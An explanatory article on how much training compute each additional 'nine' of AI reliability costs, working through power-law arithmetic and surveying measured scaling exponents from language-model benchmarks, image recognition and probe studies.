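# How much compute each additional nine of AI reliability costs

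## What are nines of reliability, loss and power laws?

A nine of reliability is a tenfold cut in a system's failure rate. A system that succeeds on 90% of its attempts has one nine, a system at 99% has two, and a system at 99.9% has three. Industry has counted this way for years. Kevin Kelly's essay *The March of Nines*, published on The Technium, describes chipmakers adding nines to the purity of their silicon crystals and web hosts advertising five nines of uptime. The same count applies to AI, where a model that usually works may still fail too often to be relied on unsupervised. AI models tend to make fewer errors when they are trained with more computation. In many measurements the improvement follows a regular curve called a power law, which can be used to work out how much computation the next nine would take.

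### Counting nines

The number of nines is the negative base-10 logarithm of the failure rate:

nines = −log₁₀(error)

Error here means task error, the share of attempts at a task that fail (one minus accuracy). An error of 0.01 is two nines. The number of nines can also be fractional. A 95% success rate is about 1.3 nines, and each halving of the error adds about 0.3.

| Success rate | Task error | Nines | Failures per 10,000 tasks |
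|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 4 | 1 |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 5 | 0.1 |

Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% reliability removes nine of every ten remaining failures, although it raises the success rate by only 0.09 percentage points. For an electricity supply, the same step cuts the time without power from nearly nine hours a year to less than one.

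Long jobs need many nines because errors accumulate. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99% of the time, all twenty succeed only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), assuming the steps fail independently and nobody catches the mistakes.

The number of nines also depends on what counts as one attempt. Kelly puts human drivers at roughly one injury collision per million miles and one death per 100 million miles, which is six nines and eight nines per mile. Per 100-mile journey, the same drivers have four nines for injury collisions and six for deaths. For an AI model, an attempt might be one exam question or a software project that would take a person a week, and three nines on exam questions imply very little about reliability on week-long projects.

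The average failure rate also doesn't cover everything engineers mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which deals with AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, treats consistency as a separate dimension. A system is consistent if it behaves the same way when run repeatedly under identical conditions. Another dimension is predictability, which includes whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model always fails on the same 1% of tasks, while a second fails at random on 1% of attempts at any task. Both have two nines, but trying again after a failure helps only with the second model.

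### Compute, loss and the shape of a power law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. Developers also find better algorithms and data that give the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by these gains, so a method that halves the operations needed for a given result doubles the effective compute of the same machines.

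In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The overall loss is the average over all tokens. A token's loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 2.30 if the probability was one tenth, and zero if the model was certain of it. Loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

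AI companies rarely publish the loss of their best models. But in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a common yardstick for AI developers. The test text came from OpenAI's codebase. OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a much later model, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses mean that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

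No model could bring the loss to zero, because earlier words do not fully determine later ones. After "I really like", one writer goes on with "chocolate" and another with "jazz", and even a perfect predictor has to divide its probability between them. Researchers call this remainder the irreducible loss. The part above it, the reducible loss, falls as models grow, and a common way to write the whole is

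L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, E the irreducible loss and A a constant. The exponent α sets how quickly the reducible part shrinks.

The second term of the formula is a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies this term by the same fraction, whatever the starting point. Task error can follow a power law too. In an invented example with an exponent of 0.25, sixteen times the compute halves the error. If one unit of compute gives an error of 40%, then 16 units give 20%, 256 units give 10% and 4,096 units give 5%. On ordinary axes, this curve falls steeply and then seems to reach a plateau, although the error is still falling. On a log-log chart, where equal distances along either axis represent equal multiples, the four points lie on a straight line with a slope of −0.25.

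On a log-log chart of task error, each tenfold drop on the vertical axis is therefore one nine. The compute multiple per nine, which is the factor by which compute must grow to add one nine, is 10^(1/α), so a steeper line means a smaller multiple. The curve for total loss bends and levels off towards E, and it becomes a straight line only after E is subtracted. Task error may also level off, at an error floor that more compute does not get below.

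A chart of progress over time does not by itself show a power law in compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Because they plotted loss against release date, the chart cannot show whether the faster decline came from larger training runs, better algorithms, better data or some combination. Raschka wanted to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

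### Loss is not task error

Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, while task error measures how often it fails at a job. Raschka makes this distinction but remarks on how well loss still tracks the performance users perceive. The two quantities move on very different scales. A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76, less than a quarter, separates GPT-3.5 from a model that, as overfeed.news reports, OpenAI credits with groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converting a loss into a number of nines requires a second function, the loss-to-error curve, which gives a model's expected error on a particular task from its loss.

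Such a curve cannot be the same for all models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its average loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any token containing Z and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

Real models show a milder version of the same gap. After pretraining, developers put a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results such as solving a science problem or writing working code. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal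 pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology columnist 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, cites Anthropic's figures for a third OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, which predicts text better than o3 (a loss of 0.876 against about 0.90) but has a lower capability score, 137.

These scores come from a composite index, so they cannot be converted into nines, but they show that pretraining loss alone does not determine how well a finished model performs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering. The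 philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

### The march of nines

The best-known statement about how much work each nine takes in AI comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken a decade, and Karpathy described a "march of nines" in which "Every single nine is the same amount of work." He was talking about work, not loss or compute. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and the second, third and fourth each take the same amount of work again. Karpathy loosely estimated that the team got through two or three nines in his about five years at Tesla, with more still to go.

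The remark was about the gap between a demonstration and a product. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986, and Karpathy took a faultless ride through Palo Alto in an early Waymo car around 2014, but dependable service was still many years off. Karpathy expects the same gap wherever failure has serious consequences. He includes production software, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

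The work was engineering, which meant encountering odd situations in the real world and patching the system's behaviour in each. Karpathy gave no figures for compute, and the claim rests on the memory of one team's experience rather than on a measured curve. Patel doubted how far the claim applies to newer models, since much of the effort in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which those models acquire from general training. Karpathy replied that he was unsure how much they acquire this way, and that language models still have many gaps to fill.

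Within days a different claim was circulating under Karpathy's name. The software vendor Superagent (2025) explained the march of nines by writing that each new nine takes as much work as all the previous ones combined. Karpathy did not say this, and the difference is large. Kelly's essay records yet another version, a belief among some technologists that each nine takes ten times the effort of the last. If the first nine costs one unit of work, the three rules give:

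| Nine | Same work each time (Karpathy) | As much as all earlier nines (misquotation) | Ten times the last nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Fourth | 1 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Fifth | 1 | 8 | 10,000 |
| Total for five nines | 5 | 16 | 11,111 |

Kelly's essay presents equal work per nine as workplace folklore, then concludes that full autonomy may take as much effort as everything spent on Waymo so far. That follows only if as many nines lie ahead as behind. Other writers keep to equal work per nine. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel writes of "comparable engineering effort" for each nine, and an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly says each nine takes about as much work as the last. The O'Reilly article also credits Karpathy with coining the phrase, whereas Kelly says it has been common in high technology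 for many years.

Karpathy's rule and a power law both describe steady progress, but under Karpathy's rule each nine adds the same amount of work, while under a power law each nine multiplies compute by the same factor. The amount of compute added under a power law therefore keeps growing, and the nines arrive at even intervals only if the available compute grows exponentially. Forecasts for the fifth nine will differ greatly depending on whether the added work or the multiplier is assumed to stay constant.

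## What does a power law imply about the cost of each nine?

### The compute multiple per nine

Suppose a model's task error follows an exact power law in training compute:

error = A · C^(−α)

Let k be the factor by which compute must grow to cut the error tenfold. The new error is A · (kC)^(−α), which equals the old error multiplied by k^(−α). Setting that multiplier to one tenth gives

k^(−α) = 1/10, so k = 10^(1/α)

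The multiple k depends only on α, not on A or C. A developer with a better starting point (a smaller A) reaches every nine with less compute, but still has to multiply that compute by k to reach the next one. Similarly, halving the error requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/α).

| Exponent α | Compute multiple to halve the error | Compute multiple per nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,000,000 | 10^20 |
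| 0.1 | 1,024 | 10^10 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |

Small errors in measuring α greatly change the estimated compute multiple per nine, because α is in the denominator of an exponent. If a researcher knows only that α lies between 0.09 and 0.11, the multiple is uncertain by a factor of about 100.

The folk rule that each nine takes ten times the effort of the last is a power law with an exponent of 1. In the version misattributed to Karpathy, each nine takes as much work as all the earlier ones together, so the total work doubles with each nine, which requires an exponent of about 3.3. Karpathy's actual rule, that each nine takes the same amount of work, doesn't fit a power law with any exponent.

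### Years per nine

If compute grows by a factor g every year, then after t years it is C₀ · g^t, where C₀ is the starting amount. Putting this into the power law and taking the negative logarithm gives

nines after t years = nines at the start + α · t · log₁₀ g

The model gains α · log₁₀ g nines every year, and therefore

years per nine = 1 / (α · log₁₀ g)

With an exponent of 0.25, each additional nine takes 4 years if compute grows tenfold a year, 6.6 years if it grows fourfold and 13.3 years if it doubles. The pace is steady only while compute's annual growth rate stays constant.

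Suppose instead that a developer adds the same amount of compute every year. Compute is then proportional to elapsed time, so elapsed time also has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/α) for each nine. With an exponent of 0.5, a developer who reaches the first nine after one year reaches the second after 100 years and the third after 10,000. Even with an exponent of 1, the developer reaches them after 1, 10 and 100 years.

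These formulas measure compute in operations. Spending rises more slowly than compute when operations get cheaper. If a dollar buys 100 times as many operations by the time a developer attempts the next nine, a 10,000-fold increase in compute needs only a 100-fold increase in spending.

Karpathy told Patel that every nine is the same amount of work. Under a power law, this is true if work is measured in tenfold increases in compute, but not if it is measured in compute itself. With an exponent of 0.25, every nine takes four tenfold increases. If the first nine takes one unit of compute, the second adds 9,999 units, the third almost 100 million and the fourth almost a trillion. The people doing the work might still find the nines equally hard if each tenfold increase takes them about as long to arrange as the one before.

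### Other shapes the curve could take

The compute needed for each additional nine depends as much on the shape of the curve as on its exponent. The table compares four invented curves that all reach 90% success with one unit of compute.

| Success rate | Power law, α = 0.25 | Error falls exponentially | Accuracy gains 5 points per tenfold compute | Power law with a 0.5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
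| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 2 | 63 | about 130,000 |
| 99.9% | 100 million | 3 | 95.5 | never |
| 99.99% | 1 trillion | 4 | 99.5 | never |

When error falls exponentially with compute C, as A · e^(−bC), each added unit of compute removes the same share of the remaining errors. Each additional nine then takes the same amount of extra compute, about 2.3/b units, whatever the starting error rate. This is Karpathy's rule applied to compute instead of work.

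The third curve is a straight line when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of compute, a common kind of chart in AI. On this line, each additional nine requires a smaller multiple of compute than the one before. The second nine multiplies compute by 63, the third by about 1.5 and the fourth by about 1.04. Such charts appear to show diminishing returns because each tenfold increase in compute adds only the same few percentage points. The line reaches 100% at 100 units of compute and would reach 105% at 1,000 units, so it has to bend somewhere before that.

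The bend can be hard to predict from early training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning, once on mathematics and once on a mixture of mathematics and code. They fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 training steps of each run, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off on several tests and on the average score, and the straight line overestimated its performance by a growing margin.

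### A power law with a floor

The last column of the table adds an error floor to the power law:

error = 0.5% + 9.5% · (C/C₀)^(−0.25)

At C₀ the error is 10%. To bring it to 1%, the second term has to shrink from 9.5% to 0.5%, a factor of 19, so compute has to grow by a factor of 19⁴, or about 130,000. Without the floor, the same improvement would take 10,000 times the starting compute. Getting from 10% to 0.6% takes about 81 million times the starting compute. No amount of compute brings the error below 0.5%, or about 2.3 nines.

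Near the start, this curve looks much like a pure power law. A 16-fold increase in compute reduces the error to 5.25%, compared with 5% without the floor. The curve's slope on a log-log chart at any point is α times (1 − floor/error), which is about 0.24 at the start, 0.125 when the error is 1% and 0.04 when it is 0.6%. A forecaster who measured only the starting slope would expect the next nine to take about 16,000 times the compute, an eighth of the true figure.

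Khatri, Madaan and colleagues encountered this problem with real data in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and tracked the share of held-out problems it solved. A power law fitted to the results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the success rate would eventually approach 100%, but the actual rate levelled off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 74%, and the power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to late data, such as the results from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

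An S-shaped curve fitted to the earlier data has an estimated ceiling of 64.5%. At high compute, this curve becomes a power law with a floor, so the two formulas differ mainly in the early part of training. The floor of roughly 35% is for one model and one training method, and other methods can have different floors. In an earlier experiment, changing only the numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

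### Ord's scaling paradox

The best-known argument that these returns are poor comes from Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Ord starts from a 2020 OpenAI paper in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. In that paper's chart, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size, but they usually have powers of 3 or less in mind. Ord concludes that AI progress has been impressive over time but poor relative to the resources used.

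The arithmetic is right, but it applies to loss. Ord's "accuracy" is not the share of tasks a model gets right, so the 10^20 figure does not give the compute needed for another nine on any particular task. Ord's own example shows that a small drop in loss can accompany a large improvement in ability. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, each increase lowers the loss by only about 19%, yet Ord agrees that each step was a very perceptible leap. The compute needed for another nine depends on the exponent for task error, which researchers have to measure separately.

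Ord also argues that the later Chinchilla study makes the picture worse, because its loss curve bends away from a straight line on a log-log chart. But the irreducible loss can cause this bend by itself, so the bend alone doesn't show that returns on the reducible part are getting worse.

Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, so that effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. Ord objects that such improvements lower only the constant in front of the power law and do not change the exponent. A single improvement does leave the compute multiple per nine unchanged, but a constant that falls threefold every year shortens the time to each nine exactly as much as a threefold annual increase in compute would. With an exponent of 0.25, a nine takes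 6.6 years at fourfold growth and 3.7 years at twelvefold growth.

Ord wrote in February 2026 that steady gains cannot continue forever if they depend on exponentially growing inputs, and that adding compute to pretraining was already becoming less effective at producing useful new abilities (*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Tremlett and Ord, 2026). Ord expected some slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027, but took no position on whether the official scaling laws would continue to hold.

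Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss then began to fall about seven times faster. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then in 2026 applied two years of research at once and used the computing capacity it had built up. gw treats this as the default hypothesis without claiming that it is certain. If it is right, g in the formula for years per nine jumped temporarily while α stayed the same. The acceleration therefore counts against Ord's view that progress from pretraining was slowing, but it is little evidence about the returns to each unit of compute.

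### Could value grow faster than compute?

Ord replies to the pessimistic case in the same essay. Technical measures may improve slowly with compute, while revenue rises quickly as those measures improve. If revenue grows more than proportionally with compute, each extra unit of compute brings in more revenue than the last, which would explain why a few companies invest as much as they can. An expensive project might also produce something enormously valuable, such as systems that can replace much of human labour, before it runs out of money.

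There is little direct evidence for this. In the discussion thread that Tremlett and Ord opened, Ben West pointed to OpenAI charts in which compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubted that the compute had caused the revenue. A causal relationship would need an exponent of almost exactly 1, which would have had to stay there through the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ord thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

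A more precise argument comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, who consider tasks made of many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with overall success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An AI with a step accuracy of 99% has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% the length rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,931. Each nine multiplies the length by about ten, even though it adds less to step accuracy than the nine before it. If the value of AI depends on the length of the tasks it can finish, benchmarks of short tasks will understate the benefit of further investment.

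The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant and that models never correct themselves. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asking them to keep a running total as words came in. Most models made almost no mistakes on the first step, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance that the total was still correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. Models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier mistakes, except for those that reasoned before answering. A model's accuracy on one isolated step can therefore greatly overstate how long a task it can finish.

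Even where the formula holds, additional nines still take a lot of compute. Under a power law, the possible task length grows in proportion to C^α. With an exponent of 0.25, a task ten times as long takes 10,000 times the compute. If an employer pays for the work by the hour, the longer task is worth ten times as much, and value keeps up with compute only if α is at least 1. For value to keep up when α is smaller, it has to rise at least as fast as length to the power 1/α, which is the fourth power in this example. West considers a constant hourly wage an implausible simplification. Value may well rise faster than length, but it is a much stronger claim that value rises with the fourth power of length.

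For a task of fixed length, each successive nine can be worth less than the one before. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a year and each failure costs it $100. Moving from 90% to 99% success saves $9 million a year, the next nine saves $900,000 and the one after that saves $90,000. A later nine is worth more than this if it lets the company stop paying people to watch the system, but the company may still have to pay some staff. Karpathy told Patel that remote staff are more involved in driverless cars than passengers might expect, though he said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's operation.

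The LessWrong post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* raises the possibility that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, so results of that kind are within reach. A mathematician can tolerate a model that fails on most attempts, because a proof needs to succeed only once and other people can check it, but a passenger in a self-driving car needs the extra nines, even though they take more compute.

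## How fast does error fall with compute in measured cases?

The compute multiple per nine depends only on the exponent α, which researchers can find only by experiment. Power laws fitted directly to the task error of language models mostly have exponents between 0.12 and 0.38. One nine takes about 200 million times as much compute at an exponent of 0.12, and less than 500 times as much at 0.38. Almost all of these fits cover less than one nine of improvement, so the multiple for a whole nine is an extrapolation.

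### Loss and image recognition, 2017 to 2024

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) found that error in vision, language and speech falls as a power law in training set size. The exponents it reports do not describe how error falls with compute.

The best-known exponent for compute, the 0.050 behind Ord's scaling paradox, comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. Ord, writing for Forethought, says the results also imply that loss falls as roughly the 13th root of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the 11th root of the amount of data. The charts behind these exponents show loss falling only about threefold, and the formula has no term for irreducible loss.

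Hoffmann and colleagues added that term in the Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). With N parameters and D tokens of training text, they fitted

L = 1.69 + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. As the budget grows, the best split makes the two reducible terms shrink at the same rate. Reducible loss then falls with compute at the exponent ab/(a + b), where a and b are the exponents for parameters and data. Here that exponent is 0.154, so a tenfold cut in reducible loss takes about 3 million times the compute.

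*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed the data from one of the study's charts and refitted the formula. The new exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, with an irreducible loss of 1.82. The exponent for compute rises to 0.178, and the multiple falls by a factor of eight, to about 400,000, even though the measurements are essentially the same.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) made an early estimate of how task error falls with computation in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which drew on 1,058 papers covering five tasks. For ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a photograph, they plotted each published model's error rate against the computation needed for one pass through its network. The slope on a log-log chart was −0.11, so computation grows as about the ninth power of one divided by the error. Adding one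 nine, which means cutting the error to a tenth, would take 10^9 times the computation (95% confidence interval 10^7 to 10^13.9).

Papers on the other four tasks rarely gave enough detail to work out the computation per pass, but more of them described the hardware used in training. Thompson and colleagues therefore also estimated the total capacity of that hardware, which reflects training rather than a single pass through the network. By that measure, the power was about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering, and around 50 for object detection, translation and picking out names in text. A power of 50 means that error had fallen almost not at all as hardware capacity increased.

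These slopes come from comparing published models that differ in design as well as compute, so they don't isolate the effect of compute. In the ImageNet analysis, compute explained 43% of the variation in performance. The range of errors was also narrow, from roughly 40% for AlexNet in 2012 to roughly 12% for NoisyStudent in 2019, a drop of about half a nine.

Thompson and colleagues warned that progress along these lines was quickly becoming unaffordable and would require much more efficient methods. They estimated that compute in leading systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, and that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2-fold a year. Ord cites later estimates from Epoch AI of fourfold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms. The two sets of estimates cover different systems, but they suggest that growth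 in compute slowed but did not stop, and that efficiency improved faster than the ImageNet trend implied.

### Twelve benchmarks measured directly

The most useful evidence for language models comes from experiments that vary compute while keeping the training method the same. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports 130 such training runs at Apple. The largest model had 17 billion parameters and was trained on about 350 billion tokens. The main runs all used the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and those used to fit the basic law all had 20 training tokens per parameter.

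They tested the models on twelve benchmarks and fitted

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

They chose this form because accuracy on several benchmarks rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and a power law in accuracy itself cannot produce that S-shaped curve.

The left-hand side is nearly the same as the error rate once errors are rare. If e is the error, then

−ln(1 − e) = e + e²/2 + e³/3 + …

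The expression equals 0.693 for an error of 50%, 0.105 for 10% and 0.01005 for 1%. It nearly equals the error when the error is small, so at high accuracy α is also the exponent for task error. At low accuracy, the error falls more slowly than α suggests. Its exponent is about 0.7 of α at 50% error and only a quarter of α at 90% error.

Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled accuracy on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. This divides the error by a constant, so it leaves the exponent unchanged.

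The appendix table of fitted coefficients appears to have the wrong column headings. The column headed "alpha" runs from 7 to 19, but even an exponent of 7 would mean that doubling compute cuts error more than 100-fold. The values match the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper if that column holds ln A and the column headed "A" holds e^(−α). The exponents below use this reading. The last column gives the approximate error of the larger models held out of the fit, calculated from the absolute and relative prediction errors.

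| Benchmark | What it tests | Exponent α | Compute multiple per nine | Error of held-out models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 0.373 | 480 | 42% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 0.287 | 3,000 | 20% |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 0.266 | 5,800 | 7% |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.226 | 27,000 | 27% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 0.207 | 69,000 | 58% |
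| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.186 | 230,000 | 48% |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 0.184 | 270,000 | 21% |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 0.182 | 310,000 | 25% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 0.175 | 510,000 | 66% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.154 | 3 million | 19% |
| LBPP | Harder programming tasks | 0.138 | 17 million | 89% |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 0.129 | 55 million | 77% |

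The median exponent is 0.185, which means each additional nine takes about 250,000 times as much compute. The same training runs produce very different curves on different tasks. The largest model used 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. Extrapolated from there, the GSM8K curve reaches 90% accuracy at about 60 times that compute, and the WebQS curve at about 300 million times.

To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. A more flexible curve, with six fitted constants instead of two, was off by 2.5 points on average.

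This accuracy is good, but it covers only a small range of error. With the median exponent, 6.7 times the compute adds only about 0.15 nines. Even the full set of runs covers less than one nine on every benchmark. SciQ covers the most, about 0.8, while most of the others cover half a nine or less. On WebQS, the error fell by only about a fifth.

The basic formula also assumes that accuracy can reach 100%. When Krajewski and colleagues allowed for a lower ceiling, the fitted ceiling was still 100% on seven benchmarks, but it was 90.3% on PIQA, 91.2% on HellaSwag and 94.7% on LAMBADA. Adding the ceiling to the formula cut its average miss from 1.5 points to 0.2 on PIQA and from 3.0 to 0.8 on HellaSwag. If those ceilings are real, models cannot get much past one nine on PIQA or HellaSwag, and the multiples in the table do not apply to those benchmarks beyond that point. The researchers thought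 the fitted ceilings of 78% for Winogrande and 51% for WebQS were probably wrong, because the models were still so far from perfect scores.

Training data also matters. A second set of runs trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages. Their accuracy still followed the same kind of curve on eight general benchmarks, but they did no better than chance on mathematics and code. An exponent for GSM8K therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on the task. All the runs stopped after pretraining, and the researchers warn that later training can change the curves.

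### More attempts make the curve steeper

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a different set of models on GSM8K. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and included checkpoints saved during training. The checkpoints span about a 100,000-fold range of compute. Each model attempted 128 problems many times, and the researchers calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

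They fitted almost the same formula with an added floor:

−ln(pass@k) = E + A / C^α

With one attempt per problem, the exponent was 0.121 and the floor E was about 2, so even unlimited compute would bring the success rate to only e^(−2), or about 14%. E fell to almost zero by about 100 attempts per problem, and the exponent rose to 0.375 at 10,000 attempts.

If the floor is ignored, the compute multiple per nine falls from about 180 million to about 460. Independent retries can make the curve steeper because their failure probabilities multiply. If all problems were equally hard and a single attempt failed with probability proportional to C^(−α), then k attempts would all fail with probability proportional to C^(−kα). Real problems vary in difficulty, and retries help much less on the hard ones that remain, so 10,000 attempts only tripled the exponent in this experiment.

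The pass@k figure counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts gives a correct answer. It equals reliability only if some method can pick out that answer. Making 10,000 attempts also takes 10,000 times as much compute as making one.

On GSM8K, Krajewski and colleagues found an exponent of 0.373 with no floor, while Pythia's single-attempt exponent was 0.121, with a floor so high that the fitted curve never reaches the first nine. Worked mathematics made up a tenth of the Apple models' training text, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Pythia's floor is also poorly determined. When Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve to parameters and tokens separately instead of to compute, the floor rose from about 2 to 3.87, which lowers the best possible success rate from 14% to about 2%.

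They also tested how far ahead such a curve can predict by hiding the checkpoint trained with the most compute, fitting the law to checkpoints trained with less, and comparing the forecast with the result. For one attempt and for 100 attempts, the forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the limit was a factor of about 30. Even in the most favourable case, gaining one nine takes about 460 times the compute, which is beyond the range in which these forecasts worked.

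### Exponents in model size

Two studies from 2026 report exponents for how error falls as the number of parameters grows. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on seven Qwen2.5 models with up to a million labelled examples. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect, for example, false statements. As the models grew from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, probe error fell from 0.18 to 0.056, with an exponent of 0.22.

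Probe error here is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen pair of examples, one of each kind, in the wrong order, so it is not a failure rate. But the experiment does show how much an exponent can vary between model families. With the same task and type of probe, doubling the model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3, which correspond to exponents of about 0.40 and 0.10. Cutting the error tenfold would take a model about 300 times as large for Qwen3.5 and more than 3 billion times as large for Ministral-3. The Ministral-3 line is based on only three models, and the line for another family, OLMo-3, is based on two.

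In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models that read questions and write their working entirely as images. They measured per-step error, the share of steps that the model gets wrong when it starts from a correct image. On text tasks, this error fell from 17.4% at 7.6 million parameters to 3.7% at 458 million. The exponent was 0.360 on text and 0.340 on a curve-tracing task. Fits to models with up to 130 million parameters predicted the error of the 458-million-parameter model to within 2% on text and 8% on curve tracing. They left two other visual tasks out of the fit because the models had stopped improving on them at 33 million parameters.

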